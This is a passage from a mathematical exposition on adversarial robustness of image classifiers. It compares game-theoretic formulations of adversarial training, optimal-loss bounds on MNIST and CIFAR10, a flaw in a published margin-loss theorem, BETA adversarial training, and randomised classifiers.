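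For a class of $M$ classifiers with losses between 0 and 1, $\mathcal R_N$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln M/N}$. With 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 training points, the attacker therefore gains at most 0.033 by randomising. For networks with $K$ bounded parameters and a loss that varies smoothly enough, a standard bound on $\mathcal R_N$ is of order $\sqrt{K/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. Image classifiers often have many more parameters than training images, in which case this bound exceeds the largest possible gap. The actual gap may still be small, but showing this would require a finer measure of capacity than the number of parameters.

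With unlimited capacity, the gap need not shrink as the sample grows. If the data form $m$ triangles like the one above, far apart and with one point at each corner, the classifier can treat each triangle separately. The values are then 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 however large $N=3m$ becomes. Extra data reduced the gap in the case of repeated points because the new points were in places where the attacker could pair them with old ones.

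### Sample values against population values

On average, the sample game makes $V_{\text{lead}}$ and $V_{\text{sim}}$ look too low. Write $R_N(\theta)$ for the robust loss on $N$ random training points. For a $\theta$ chosen before the data arrive, the expected value of $R_N(\theta)$ is the population robust loss $R_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$. The classifier chooses $\theta$ after seeing the data, however, and can exploit the accidents of the sample:

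$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_\theta R_N(\theta)\Big]\;\le\;\min_\theta\mathbb E\big[R_N(\theta)\big]=\min_\theta R_{\mathcal D}(\theta).$$

The left-hand side is the average sample $V_{\text{lead}}$, and the right-hand side is the population $V_{\text{lead}}$. The same proof works for $V_{\text{sim}}$ if we replace $\theta$ with a distribution $p$ and the loss with its average over $p$. Here the population attacker may use the label, so its best reply is the worst shift for each labelled input.

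The bias can't grow as the sample gets larger. The robust loss on $N+1$ points is the average of the $N+1$ losses that each leave out one point. The minimum of an average is at least the average of the minimums, so the expected sample value never falls when $N$ increases by one.

With few points and a flexible classifier, the bias can be severe. In the previous section's example, the two bell curves were centred at $-2$ and $2$, the classes were equally likely, and the attack radius was 0.5. The boundary at 0 had an error rate of 6.7% under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves that a linear classifier is optimal among all measurable classifiers for such a pair, so 6.7% is the population value. With two random draws, the sample value averages 0.4%, because both points often belong to the same class, and when they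 don't, they are usually more than 1 apart.

The triangle shows all three biases. Each training point is drawn at random from the corners. With three draws, if all the points land on one corner (probability 1/9), no attack causes an error and all three values are zero. If they land on two corners (probability 2/3), the attacker moves every point to the same midpoint, the classifier answers with the majority label, and all three values are 1/3. The values differ only if the points land on three different corners (probability 2/9), in which case they are 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. The table gives the averages for two, three and four draws.

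| Data | $V_{\text{lead}}$ | $V_{\text{sim}}$ | $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 random points, average | 9/27 (0.333) | 9/27 (0.333) | 9/27 (0.333) |
| 3 random points, average | 10/27 (0.370) | 9/27 (0.333) | 8/27 (0.296) |
| 4 random points, average | 11/27 (0.407) | 11/27 (0.407) | 11/27 (0.407) |
| Population, one shift per labelled input | 2/3 (0.667) | 1/2 (0.500) | 1/3 (0.333) |

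With three points, even the largest average is well below the population's $V_{\text{sim}}$. A small training set can therefore hide the difference between the games as well as lower their values.

The average $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ is too low with three points and too high with four. The classifier lowers the value by fitting its reply to the particular sample. The attacker raises it by shifting copies of the same input differently, which a population attacker limited to one shift per labelled input can't do. As $N$ grows, the sample value in the triangle approaches 1/2, not 1/3.

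If the population attacker may shift inputs at random, the maxmin and simultaneous games have the same population value. The sample $V_{\text{sim}}$ is too low on average, and the sample $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ never exceeds it, so the sample $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ is also too low on average.

### When the gaps vanish

If the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters, the classifier gains nothing from randomising, and $V_{\text{lead}}=V_{\text{sim}}$. This is because, by Jensen's inequality, the average parameter vector of any distribution has no higher loss against any attack than the distribution itself. Logistic regression meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't. The attacker may still gain from randomising. For example, with a single training point at 0, an attack radius of 1, a parameter $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss $(x'-\theta)^2$, a classifier that moves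 first does best with $\theta=0$, which gives a loss of 1. An attacker who moves first and picks $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability guarantees an expected loss of at least 1. If the attacker instead commits to a single $x'$, the classifier sets $\theta=x'$ and the loss is 0.

The choice of loss matters even when the classifier is unrestricted. If the classifier in the triangle reports probabilities and is scored by cross-entropy, which is convex in those probabilities, it can report one half for each of the two possible classes in every overlap. This gives $V_{\text{lead}}=V_{\text{sim}}=\ln2\approx0.693$, so the first gap disappears. The second gap remains because the attacker can still pair only two of the three points, which gives $V_{\text{maxmin}}=\tfrac23\ln2\approx0.462$.

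With two classes, an unrestricted classifier and the 0-1 loss, all three values agree on every training set. The proof uses a graph whose vertices are the training points. An edge joins two points if they have different labels and lie at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so that the attacker can move both to the same place. A fixed classifier can be correct on the whole $\varepsilon$-ball around each point in a set only if no edge joins two points in that set. The remaining points must therefore include at least one end of every edge, so they form a vertex cover. If $\tau$ is the size of the smallest vertex cover, $V_{\text{lead}}=\tau/N$.

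An attacker who commits first can choose a matching, which is a set of lines with no dot in common, and move the two ends of each line to the same point. The classifier then gets at least one of each pair wrong, so $V_{\text{maxmin}}\ge\nu/N$, where $\nu$ is the size of the largest matching. If the graph's lines only run between two groups, $\nu=\tau$ by König's theorem. So $V_{\text{maxmin}}\ge V_{\text{lead}}$, and by the general ordering all three values are equal.

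In the triangle, the largest matching has one line and the smallest vertex cover has two dots, which gives the values 1/3 and 2/3. König's theorem doesn't apply because the graph contains a cycle of odd length, which can't occur with only two groups. Three classes don't guarantee a gap, because the values differ only when the attack radius is between 0.5 and 0.577. Below 0.5, no balls overlap and all three values are zero. From 0.577 upwards, the attacker can move all three points to the centre, so all three values are 2/3.

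If every pair of training points with different labels is more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the graph has no edges and all three values are zero. This holds for any number of classes, and for networks if the hypothesis class contains one that correctly classifies every point in the $\varepsilon$-balls around the training points. The zero values occur only with the 0-1 loss, since cross-entropy stays positive when the parameters are bounded.

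### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes). For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

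| Dataset | Usual $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds $2\varepsilon$. The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 examples, which are two copies of one picture with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet has similar exceptions, with three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. With these examples excluded, an unrestricted classifier could reach zero 0-1 loss on the training set in all three games.

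Yang and colleagues also give an explicit classifier that measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, an input in class $y$ starts at distance 0 from $y$ and at least $2r$ from every other class. Moving it by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from $y$ and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same. These distances also change gradually with the input, and Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on such data.

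The argument is weaker for new data, because the classifier needs the distance to every possible member of a class, and a finite sample contains only some of those members. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect robustness on the true distribution, but argue that close pairs with different labels must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that an image can be far from every other class and still lie closer to one of them than to the other images of its own class. It reports 78.85% accuracy for the nearest-neighbour classifier on Restricted ImageNet. So although zero robust loss on the training set is easy to achieve in principle, a method that achieves it may still misclassify many new images.

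Sample values tend to be lower than the population value, so if a sample value is well above zero, the population value is probably positive too. For the same reason, a sample value of zero is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists for the population.

### Optimal losses computed from real data

At larger radii the balls start to overlap, and the graph becomes useful in practice. Bhagoji and colleagues express the optimal two-class loss in terms of the minimum cost of transporting one class onto the other, where the cost of moving a point is 0 if its target is at most $2\varepsilon$ away and 1 otherwise. If the classes are equally common and the minimum cost is $C$, the optimal loss is $(1-C)/2$. On finite data, standard software can find $C$ by computing the largest matching in the graph. Since all three values agree for two classes, this calculation gives the value for every order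 of play.

The experiments used 2,000 training images from each of the third and seventh classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10. When distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the optimal loss was almost always zero. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it became substantial only at a radius of 0.5, where the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

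With straight-line distance, the optimal loss rose more gradually, and the loss of adversarially trained networks stayed above it. Training no longer converged beyond radii of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR10. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that too many images lie close to the boundary after an attack. That explanation is hard to accept for CIFAR10, because Dai and colleagues found that the nearest image of the other class is on average about 10 away for both classes. Most balls therefore don't begin to overlap until a radius of about 5. The network or its training algorithm is a more likely cause.

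For more than two classes, Dai and colleagues compute the optimal loss by linear programming. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a randomised classifier labels point $i$ correctly under the worst shift. Whenever the attacker can bring a group $e$ of differently labelled points to the same place, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, because only one label can be right there. With equally weighted training points,

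$$1-V_{\text{sim}}=\max_{q\ge0}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nq_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\ \text{ for every such group } e.$$

A group can be a single point, so no $q_i$ exceeds 1. In the triangle, the groups of two give $q_1=q_2=q_3=1/2$. The dual of this program gives the attacker's randomised strategy. Finding $V_{\text{lead}}$ requires restricting every $q_i$ to 0 or 1, which makes the problem NP-hard. Randomisation therefore lowers the optimum and makes it easier to compute.

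*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) applies the same idea to cross-entropy. Minimising this loss over the graph is a convex problem, which a specialised algorithm solves within tens of seconds for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10.

Dai and colleagues first used three classes with 1,000 images each and measured perturbations by straight-line distance. On CIFAR10's planes, birds and ships, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, could not get the training loss much below 0.6 at a radius where the optimum was close to zero. They measured the trained network's loss with a strong attack that may miss some errors, so the true gap is at least as large. Larger networks helped slightly at a radius of 1 and hardly at all at larger radii. At a radius of 3, the loss rose from 0.57 on the full training set to 0.64 after they removed images that even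 the optimal classifier can't reliably label.

For all ten classes, the exact program would need every group of up to ten conflicting images, and there are too many to include. Dai and colleagues included only small groups, which gives a lower bound on $V_{\text{sim}}$, and also computed an upper bound on $V_{\text{lead}}$. Since $V_{\text{sim}}\le V_{\text{lead}}$, both values lie between these bounds. The bounds were nearly equal at small radii and began to separate sharply at a radius of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR10. Randomising over unrestricted classifiers therefore gains very little on these training sets at commonly used radii. Including groups of three or more also made little difference. On CIFAR10 at a radius of 3, there were 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but adding them did not change the lower bound.

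Dai and colleagues did not compute $V_{\text{maxmin}}$, but their lower bound based on pairs also bounds it from below. For equally weighted points, the largest matching is at least two thirds of the optimum for pairwise conflicts, with the triangle as the worst case, so $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ is at least two thirds of their bound. When all these numbers are close to zero, the order of moves makes little difference to an unrestricted classifier.

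None of this carries over directly to a network of fixed size. Its three values may be far above the unrestricted optimum and far apart from each other, and no one has computed them for a realistic network. Dai and colleagues point out that the difference between a trained network's loss and the optimum reflects both the limits of the hypothesis class and the failures of the training algorithm. Their method can't separate the two.

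Their results also show how sample size affects the optimal loss on real images. They computed this loss for the digits 1, 4 and 7 on the full MNIST training set, on the first 1,000 training images of each digit, and on the test set, which has about 1,000 images of each.

| Attack radius | Optimal loss, test set | Optimal loss, 1,000 training images per digit | Optimal loss, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
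| 2 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.49% | 1.93% | 2.60% |
| 3 | 7.73% | 8.77% | 10.98% |
| 3.5 | 21.81% | 22.83% | 25.87% |

The full training set, with about 6,000 images per digit, has the highest optimal loss in every row. Adding images fills the space between the classes and creates more conflicts, as the bias argument predicts. At a radius of 3, the loss on the smaller training sample is a fifth lower than on the full set, which is also only a sample. If a defence's robust loss on 1,000 images per digit seems close to the optimum, the sample size may be part of the reason, so the defence's loss and the computed optimum should be measured on the same images.

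## The leader-follower game: what standard adversarial training optimises

A developer who trains a robust network on a fixed data set is solving the leader-follower version of the sample game. The classifier's best first move is a $\theta$ that minimises $R_N(\theta)$, the robust loss on the training set, which is also the objective of min-max adversarial training. Every equilibrium $\theta^*$ minimises $R_N$, and every minimiser of $R_N$, together with a best reply, is an equilibrium. Gao and colleagues offer this equivalence as a theoretical explanation of why adversarial training is one of the most effective defences, but the explanation is incomplete because the equivalence doesn't show that the minimum is low or that training reaches it.

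### One training step

Each step starts with a small batch of training examples. For each example, the algorithm looks for a bad shift $\delta$ by projected gradient ascent (PGD). It starts at a point in the ball of allowed shifts and repeats the update

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(C_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns $\delta$ to the nearest allowed shift. If $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel, projecting simply means cutting every coordinate off at $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The algorithm then holds the shifts fixed and moves the weights against the average gradient of the loss at the $B$ shifted examples in the batch, with learning rate $\eta$:

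$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\nabla_\theta L\big(C_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses $\varepsilon=8/255$, $\alpha=2/255$ and usually ten ascent steps for CIFAR10. With ten steps, each weight update needs eleven gradient computations instead of one.

The weight update treats the worst shift as fixed, even though it changes with $\theta$. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth in $\theta$ and only one shift is worst, the gradient of the robust loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that shift. Mądry and colleagues state a stronger version, in which a step against the gradient at any worst shift lowers the robust loss as long as that gradient isn't zero. This stronger version can fail when several shifts tie for worst.

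Suppose a single positive training point lies at $(0,\,0.15)$, the attack radius is 0.1 per coordinate, and a linear classifier has weights $\theta=(0,1)$ and loss $-\theta\cdot x'$. The first weight is zero, so the attacker can move the first coordinate anywhere within the radius without changing the loss. One worst-case attack moves the point to $(-0.1,\,0.05)$. A gradient step there with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to $(-0.1,\,1.05)$. The loss at that point falls from $-0.05$ to $-0.0625$, but the attacker can now choose $(0.1,\,0.05)$ instead, where the loss is $-0.0425$. The step has therefore raised the robust loss, and a smaller learning rate would have raised it too. Increasing only the second weight would have lowered it.

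*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes this flaw to relying on a single adversarial example. It describes a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (Latorre et al., 2023), which uses several adversarial examples for each input to approximate the direction of steepest descent.

### When the search for shifts is inexact

The loss of a neural network usually has many local maxima within the ball, and projected ascent may stop at a poor one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a suboptimal shift can give a useless direction for the weights, or a zero gradient that stops training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search, but that in practice training still seems to produce robust networks, at least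 against the type of perturbation used in training.

A definition from Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, separates the two players' errors. Their paper concerns games in which the leader's choice restricts the follower's options, which doesn't happen in adversarial training, but the definition still applies. Let $\hat\theta$ and $\hat A$ be the network and the attack at the end of training, and suppose that

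$$\max_A\varphi(\hat\theta,A)-b\;\le\;\varphi(\hat\theta,\hat A)\;\le\;V_{\text{lead}}+a.$$

Here $b$ limits how far the attack falls short of the best reply, and $a$ limits how far the measured loss exceeds the equilibrium value. Together the inequalities give

$$R_N(\hat\theta)\le V_{\text{lead}}+a+b.$$

The developer observes only $\varphi(\hat\theta,\hat A)$. A low value may mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak, and the developer can't tell which from the training loss. Minimising over $\theta$ makes this ambiguity worse, because it tends to select networks on which the search for an attack fails.

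In an extreme case, Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 using the single gradient-sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues as the attack. By the end of training, the network correctly labelled 94.2% of test images altered in this way but only 75.4% of unaltered ones, so the attack was making images easier to classify. Ten steps of projected ascent reduced the network's accuracy to 1.5%.

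### What an exact equilibrium guarantees

If both searches were exact, $\theta^*$ would have the lowest robust training loss in the hypothesis class, for the chosen loss and attack radius. With cross-entropy this implies something about accuracy. A network that mislabels an input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss there is at least $\ln2$. Hence

$$\text{adversarial accuracy on the training set}\;\ge\;1-\frac{V_{\text{lead}}}{\ln2}.$$

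A robust loss of 0.1, for example, means that no allowed attack can cause errors on more than 14.4% of the training points. The bound is not useful once the loss exceeds 0.69. It also does not imply that $\theta^*$ has the highest adversarial accuracy in the class.

### Does the margin loss maximise adversarial accuracy?

Gao and colleagues claim that the margin loss from the second section does close this gap. This loss, also called the Carlini-Wagner loss, is $L_{\text{cw}}(z,y)=\max_{l\ne y}z_l-z_y$ for scores $z$, and it is negative exactly when the right label has the highest score. According to their theorem, a leader-follower equilibrium with this loss has the highest adversarial accuracy of all networks with the same structure. They prove the theorem for the population game and state that a similar argument covers a finite training set.

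Their proof introduces a second loss that is $-1$ when the margin loss $L_{\text{cw}}$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Its average over the data after the worst shifts is minus the adversarial accuracy. The proof correctly shows that a shift which maximises the margin loss also maximises the second loss, because the second loss never falls when the margin loss rises. The last line concludes that a $\theta$ which minimises the average margin loss also minimises the average second loss. This doesn't follow. Only the order of the losses matters when the attacker maximises at each point separately, but their sizes also matter when the classifier minimises an average.

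A counterexample with three training points shows that the conclusion is false. The classifier is the sign of $wx$ with $|w|\le1$, the attack radius is 0.1, and the margin loss is $-ywx$.

| Training point | Worst-case loss, $w=1$ | Correct under attack | Worst-case loss, $w=-1$ | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.2$, positive | $-0.1$ | yes | $0.3$ | no |
| $x=-0.2$, negative | $-0.1$ | yes | $0.3$ | no |
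| $x=-1$, positive | $1.1$ | no | $-0.9$ | yes |
| Average | $0.3$ | 2/3 | $-0.1$ | 1/3 |

The robust loss is $0.2w+0.1|w|$, which is lowest at $w=-1$. The equilibrium classifier therefore has an adversarial accuracy of 1/3, while $w=1$ achieves 2/3. The loss is lower at $w=-1$ because the point at $-1$ is far from the boundary, and its large margin outweighs the two errors. Cross-entropy fails here too, since its robust loss is lowest at about $w=-0.62$, which gives the same labels as $w=-1$.

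The claim can fail even if some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Suppose the positive points are $(0.5,-0.8)$ and $(0.5,3)$, the negative points are $(-0.5,0.8)$ and $(-0.5,-3)$, and the attacker can again change each coordinate by 0.1. The classifier is the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, with all three parameters between $-1$ and 1. Setting $w_1=1$ and $w_2=b=0$ gives an adversarial accuracy of 100%. The robust margin loss is

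$$-0.5w_1-1.1w_2+0.1\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big),$$

which is lowest at $w_1=w_2=1$ for any $b$. The classifier then gets at least one of the four points wrong, whatever the value of $b$.

Both examples depend on the limited choice of classifiers. The claim is nearly true when there are two labels and the score $f$ can be any function with values between $-1$ and 1. For each threshold $t$, let $e_t$ be the error rate under attack of the classifier that labels $x$ positive when $f(x)>t$. The robust margin loss, with $yf$ as the margin, is then the average of $2e_t-1$ over all $t$ between $-1$ and 1. An unrestricted classifier minimises this average by taking an optimal labelling and giving every input a score of $-1$ or 1, but a network of fixed structure may be unable to do so. Ties are a problem even without restrictions. If one input is positive half the time and negative half the time, a score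 of zero everywhere attains the lowest margin loss without classifying anything correctly.

Statisticians study this problem as consistency. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) defines a surrogate loss as consistent if any sequence of classifiers that minimises it in the limit also minimises the target loss in the limit. Work cited in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no convex loss is consistent under attack. With two labels, the Carlini-Wagner loss is linear in the margin and therefore convex.

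The same paper cites a more positive result, that the $\rho$-margin loss is consistent under attack for typical function classes. This loss is 1 for errors, 0 for margins above $\rho$, and falls linearly in between. It is never negative, so large margins can't outweigh errors as easily. In the three-point example it selects $w=1$ if $\rho=0.1$, but with $\rho=10$ it is almost linear over the relevant range and selects $w=-1$. So the result doesn't guarantee consistency in general for a small, bounded class.

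An earlier mistake of this kind involved calibration, a simpler condition than consistency that one can check input by input. For ordinary errors and convex margin losses, calibration implies consistency over all measurable functions. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) explains that this implication can fail under attack, and criticises a 2020 paper for relying on it.

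No corrected version of Gao and colleagues' theorem seems to have appeared, and the abstract of a later workshop paper, *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* (Gao, Yu and Liu, 2023), repeats the claim. Some member of the class always has the highest adversarial accuracy on the sample, because this accuracy can take only $N+1$ values, but training with the margin loss is not guaranteed to find it.

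The error also affects Gao and colleagues' result on the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. They add $\lambda$ times the ordinary loss to the robust loss, and correctly prove that the new minimiser has a robust loss at least as high and an ordinary loss at least as low as the old one. Their claim that adversarial accuracy can't rise, however, relies on the faulty theorem.

### Many networks share the best training accuracy

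Gao and colleagues' result about ties doesn't depend on the faulty theorem. They show that the networks that tie for the highest adversarial accuracy on a finite training set fill a full-dimensional region of parameter space. In the first section's example, every threshold between 0.55 and 0.6 classifies all four points correctly under attack.

The proof assumes that the trained parameters are random, so that no training point has a worst-case margin of exactly zero. A small enough change in $\theta$ then preserves the sign of every worst-case margin, so the accuracy doesn't change. At a maximum of the accuracy, the assumption is unnecessary. Every point that the network classifies correctly throughout its $\varepsilon$-ball remains so after a small enough change in $\theta$, so the accuracy can't fall, and it can't rise above the maximum.

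A developer can therefore choose among the tied networks by a second criterion, such as accuracy on unaltered inputs. Gao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR10 with two small convolutional networks and an attack radius of 8/255. They trained each network adversarially with the margin loss, then retrained it on the ordinary loss while limiting the change in parameters to 1%, 2% or 3%.

| Limit on parameter change | Network 1, ordinary accuracy | Network 1, adversarial accuracy | Network 2, ordinary accuracy | Network 2, adversarial accuracy |
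|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 45.718% | 29.018% | 72.156% | 40.080% |
| 1% | 46.762% | 28.996% | 75.284% | 40.076% |
| 2% | 46.814% | 28.980% | 75.344% | 40.036% |
| 3% | 46.828% | 28.958% | 75.408% | 40.060% |

Ordinary accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the first network and 3.3 points for the second, nearly all of it within the 1% limit. Gao and colleagues report the second gain as 2.252 points in their text, but the figures in their table differ by 3.252. The largest falls in adversarial accuracy were 0.060 and 0.044 points, or 30 and 22 of the 50,000 images.

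These results show that accuracy on unaltered images can improve with almost no loss of measured robustness. They don't show that either network had the highest possible adversarial accuracy to begin with. Gao and colleagues infer this from the use of the margin loss, but the counterexamples show that the inference doesn't hold in general. Gao and colleagues also don't name the attack used to measure adversarial accuracy, and a stronger one might reveal a larger fall. The sample size matches CIFAR10's training set, so the figures probably don't measure performance on new images.

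### Different objectives for the classifier and the attacker

The sound part of Gao and colleagues' proof shows that an attacker who picks a shift that maximises the margin loss causes an error whenever any allowed shift can. Robey and colleagues use this fact to redesign adversarial training, and Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), presents the same argument.

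They observe that maximising cross-entropy is a poor way to look for errors. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label, but an error occurs only when a rival label has a higher probability. Suppose there are ten labels and two possible shifts. The first leaves the correct label with probability 0.11, one rival with 0.09 and the others with 0.10 each. The second gives the correct label 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first shift and 0.71 for the second. The attacker therefore picks the first, although only the second causes an error.

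Robey and colleagues also give an example with an explicit classifier. Its scores for three labels are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, the input is $(0,-1)$, the first label is correct, and the attacker can move the input by up to 0.8 in straight-line distance. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still right. A diagonal shift to $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives scores of 0.43, $-0.57$ and 0.57, so the classifier picks the third label. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy misses this error because bringing both wrong labels close to the correct one raises the loss more than putting one of them ahead.

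In their formulation the attacker maximises the margin and the classifier minimises cross-entropy at the resulting shift:

$$\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^NL_{\text{ce}}\big(C_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\delta_i^*\in\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{cw}}\big(C_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. The classifier still moves first, but the game is no longer zero-sum, so the ordering of the three equilibrium values doesn't apply.

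Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs a separate ascent for each wrong label $j$ to maximise the margin $z_j-z_y$, then keeps the shift with the largest margin. BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) updates the weights on the cross-entropy at that shift. On CIFAR10, the attack runs nine searches per image instead of one and discards eight of the resulting shifts. Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed variant that uses all nine shifts and gives more weight to those with larger margins.

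They conclude that the standard use of a surrogate loss voids all guarantees of robustness. That goes too far. Let $\ell=L_{\text{ce}}/\ln2$, so that $\ell$ is at least 1 whenever the network makes an error, and let $\delta_i^*$ be BETA's ideal shift. Then

$$\text{error rate under attack}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i+\delta_i^*)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(x_i+\delta).$$

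Here $\ell(x_i+\delta)$ is the scaled loss at the shifted input, and the right-hand side is the scaled robust loss that standard adversarial training minimises. This loss still bounds the error rate, though BETA's bound is tighter. Standard training does not guarantee that the shifts it finds are the ones that cause errors. This matters most when developers use the same shifts to estimate accuracy under attack.

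A tighter bound doesn't guarantee the highest adversarial accuracy either. With two labels, cross-entropy rises with the margin, so both attackers choose the same shifts and BETA-AT has the same objective as standard adversarial training. In the three-point counterexample, it would also select a negative $w$ and classify only one point correctly. With three or more labels, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies BETA-AT's weight update, because the update holds the shift fixed and that shift need not maximise the loss that the classifier is minimising.

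Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. They report test accuracy for the checkpoint that did best on a validation set and for the last checkpoint. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training, and APGD is projected ascent with an adaptive step size. The number after each training method is its number of ascent steps.

| Training method | Unaltered images, best / last | 40-step PGD, best / last | APGD, best / last |
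|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 | 83.7% / 83.2% | 45.9% / 39.5% | 44.4% / 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.6% / 81.4% | 47.8% / 42.9% | 43.3% / 41.3% |
| MART, 10 | 78.8% / 77.2% | 48.4% / 41.6% | 45.0% / 42.9% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.4% / 85.3% | 45.2% / 45.0% | 44.3% / 44.1% |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.1% / 81.7% | 49.2% / 48.7% | 45.3% / 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT with ten steps is about as robust as standard training and somewhat more accurate on unaltered images. It is more robust at the last checkpoint, where the standard network has lost 6.5 points against 40-step PGD and BETA-AT only 0.2. On this basis, Robey and colleagues claim that their method eliminates robust overfitting. Against APGD, however, the standard network loses only 1.7 points. The last standard checkpoint is also more accurate under APGD than under PGD, so APGD must have missed errors there. The size of the benefit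 therefore depends on the attack. A developer can get most of the benefit by keeping the best checkpoint from standard training, without the extra searches that make BETA-AT considerably slower.

When used to attack trained networks, BETA finds almost as many errors as AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. On nine leading CIFAR10 models, its estimates of adversarial accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster on average.

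Robey and colleagues believe that robust overfitting results from the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. Their experiment is consistent with this, but BETA-AT also changes how the algorithm searches for shifts and how much computation the search uses. Training on two classes would be a cleaner test, because the mismatch in the attacker's objective disappears with only two classes. If robust overfitting still occurred, that mismatch could not be its only cause.

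## The simultaneous game: randomised classifiers and how they are computed

Adversarial training produces one network. To play a mixed equilibrium of the sample game, a developer trains several and has the server draw one at random for each query.

### Why the draw has to stay secret

Suppose the networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ have probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. For each training point, the attacker picks the shift that does the most damage on average over the networks. The robust loss of the mixture is therefore

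$$R_N(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\sum_{k=1}^K\pi_k\,L\big(C_{\theta_k}(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

An attacker who learns the draw can choose a separate shift for each network. The maximum then moves inside the sum over networks, and the loss becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\pi_k\,R_N(\theta_k)\;\ge\;\min_kR_N(\theta_k)\;\ge\;V_{\text{lead}}.$$

If the attacker learns which classifier was drawn, the mixture does no better than its best member, so the developer might as well use only that network. In the triangle example, the loss of the equal mixture of two classifiers rises from 1/2 to 1 when the attacker learns the draw.

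If the server draws a network once a day, an attacker can identify it by sending a few inputs on which the networks disagree. A predictable random number generator also reveals the draw. Drawing a new network for every query prevents the first attack, but the attacker can still send the same altered input repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 97%. $V_{\text{sim}}$ counts only a single attempt, so it is less well suited to applications such as spam filtering, where an attacker can easily resend a message.

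### Drawing a network or averaging the outputs

A developer with several networks could also run all of them on every input and average their scores. The result is a single deterministic classifier, so the attacker knows which label it will output. It can be either more or less robust than using one network drawn at random for each input.

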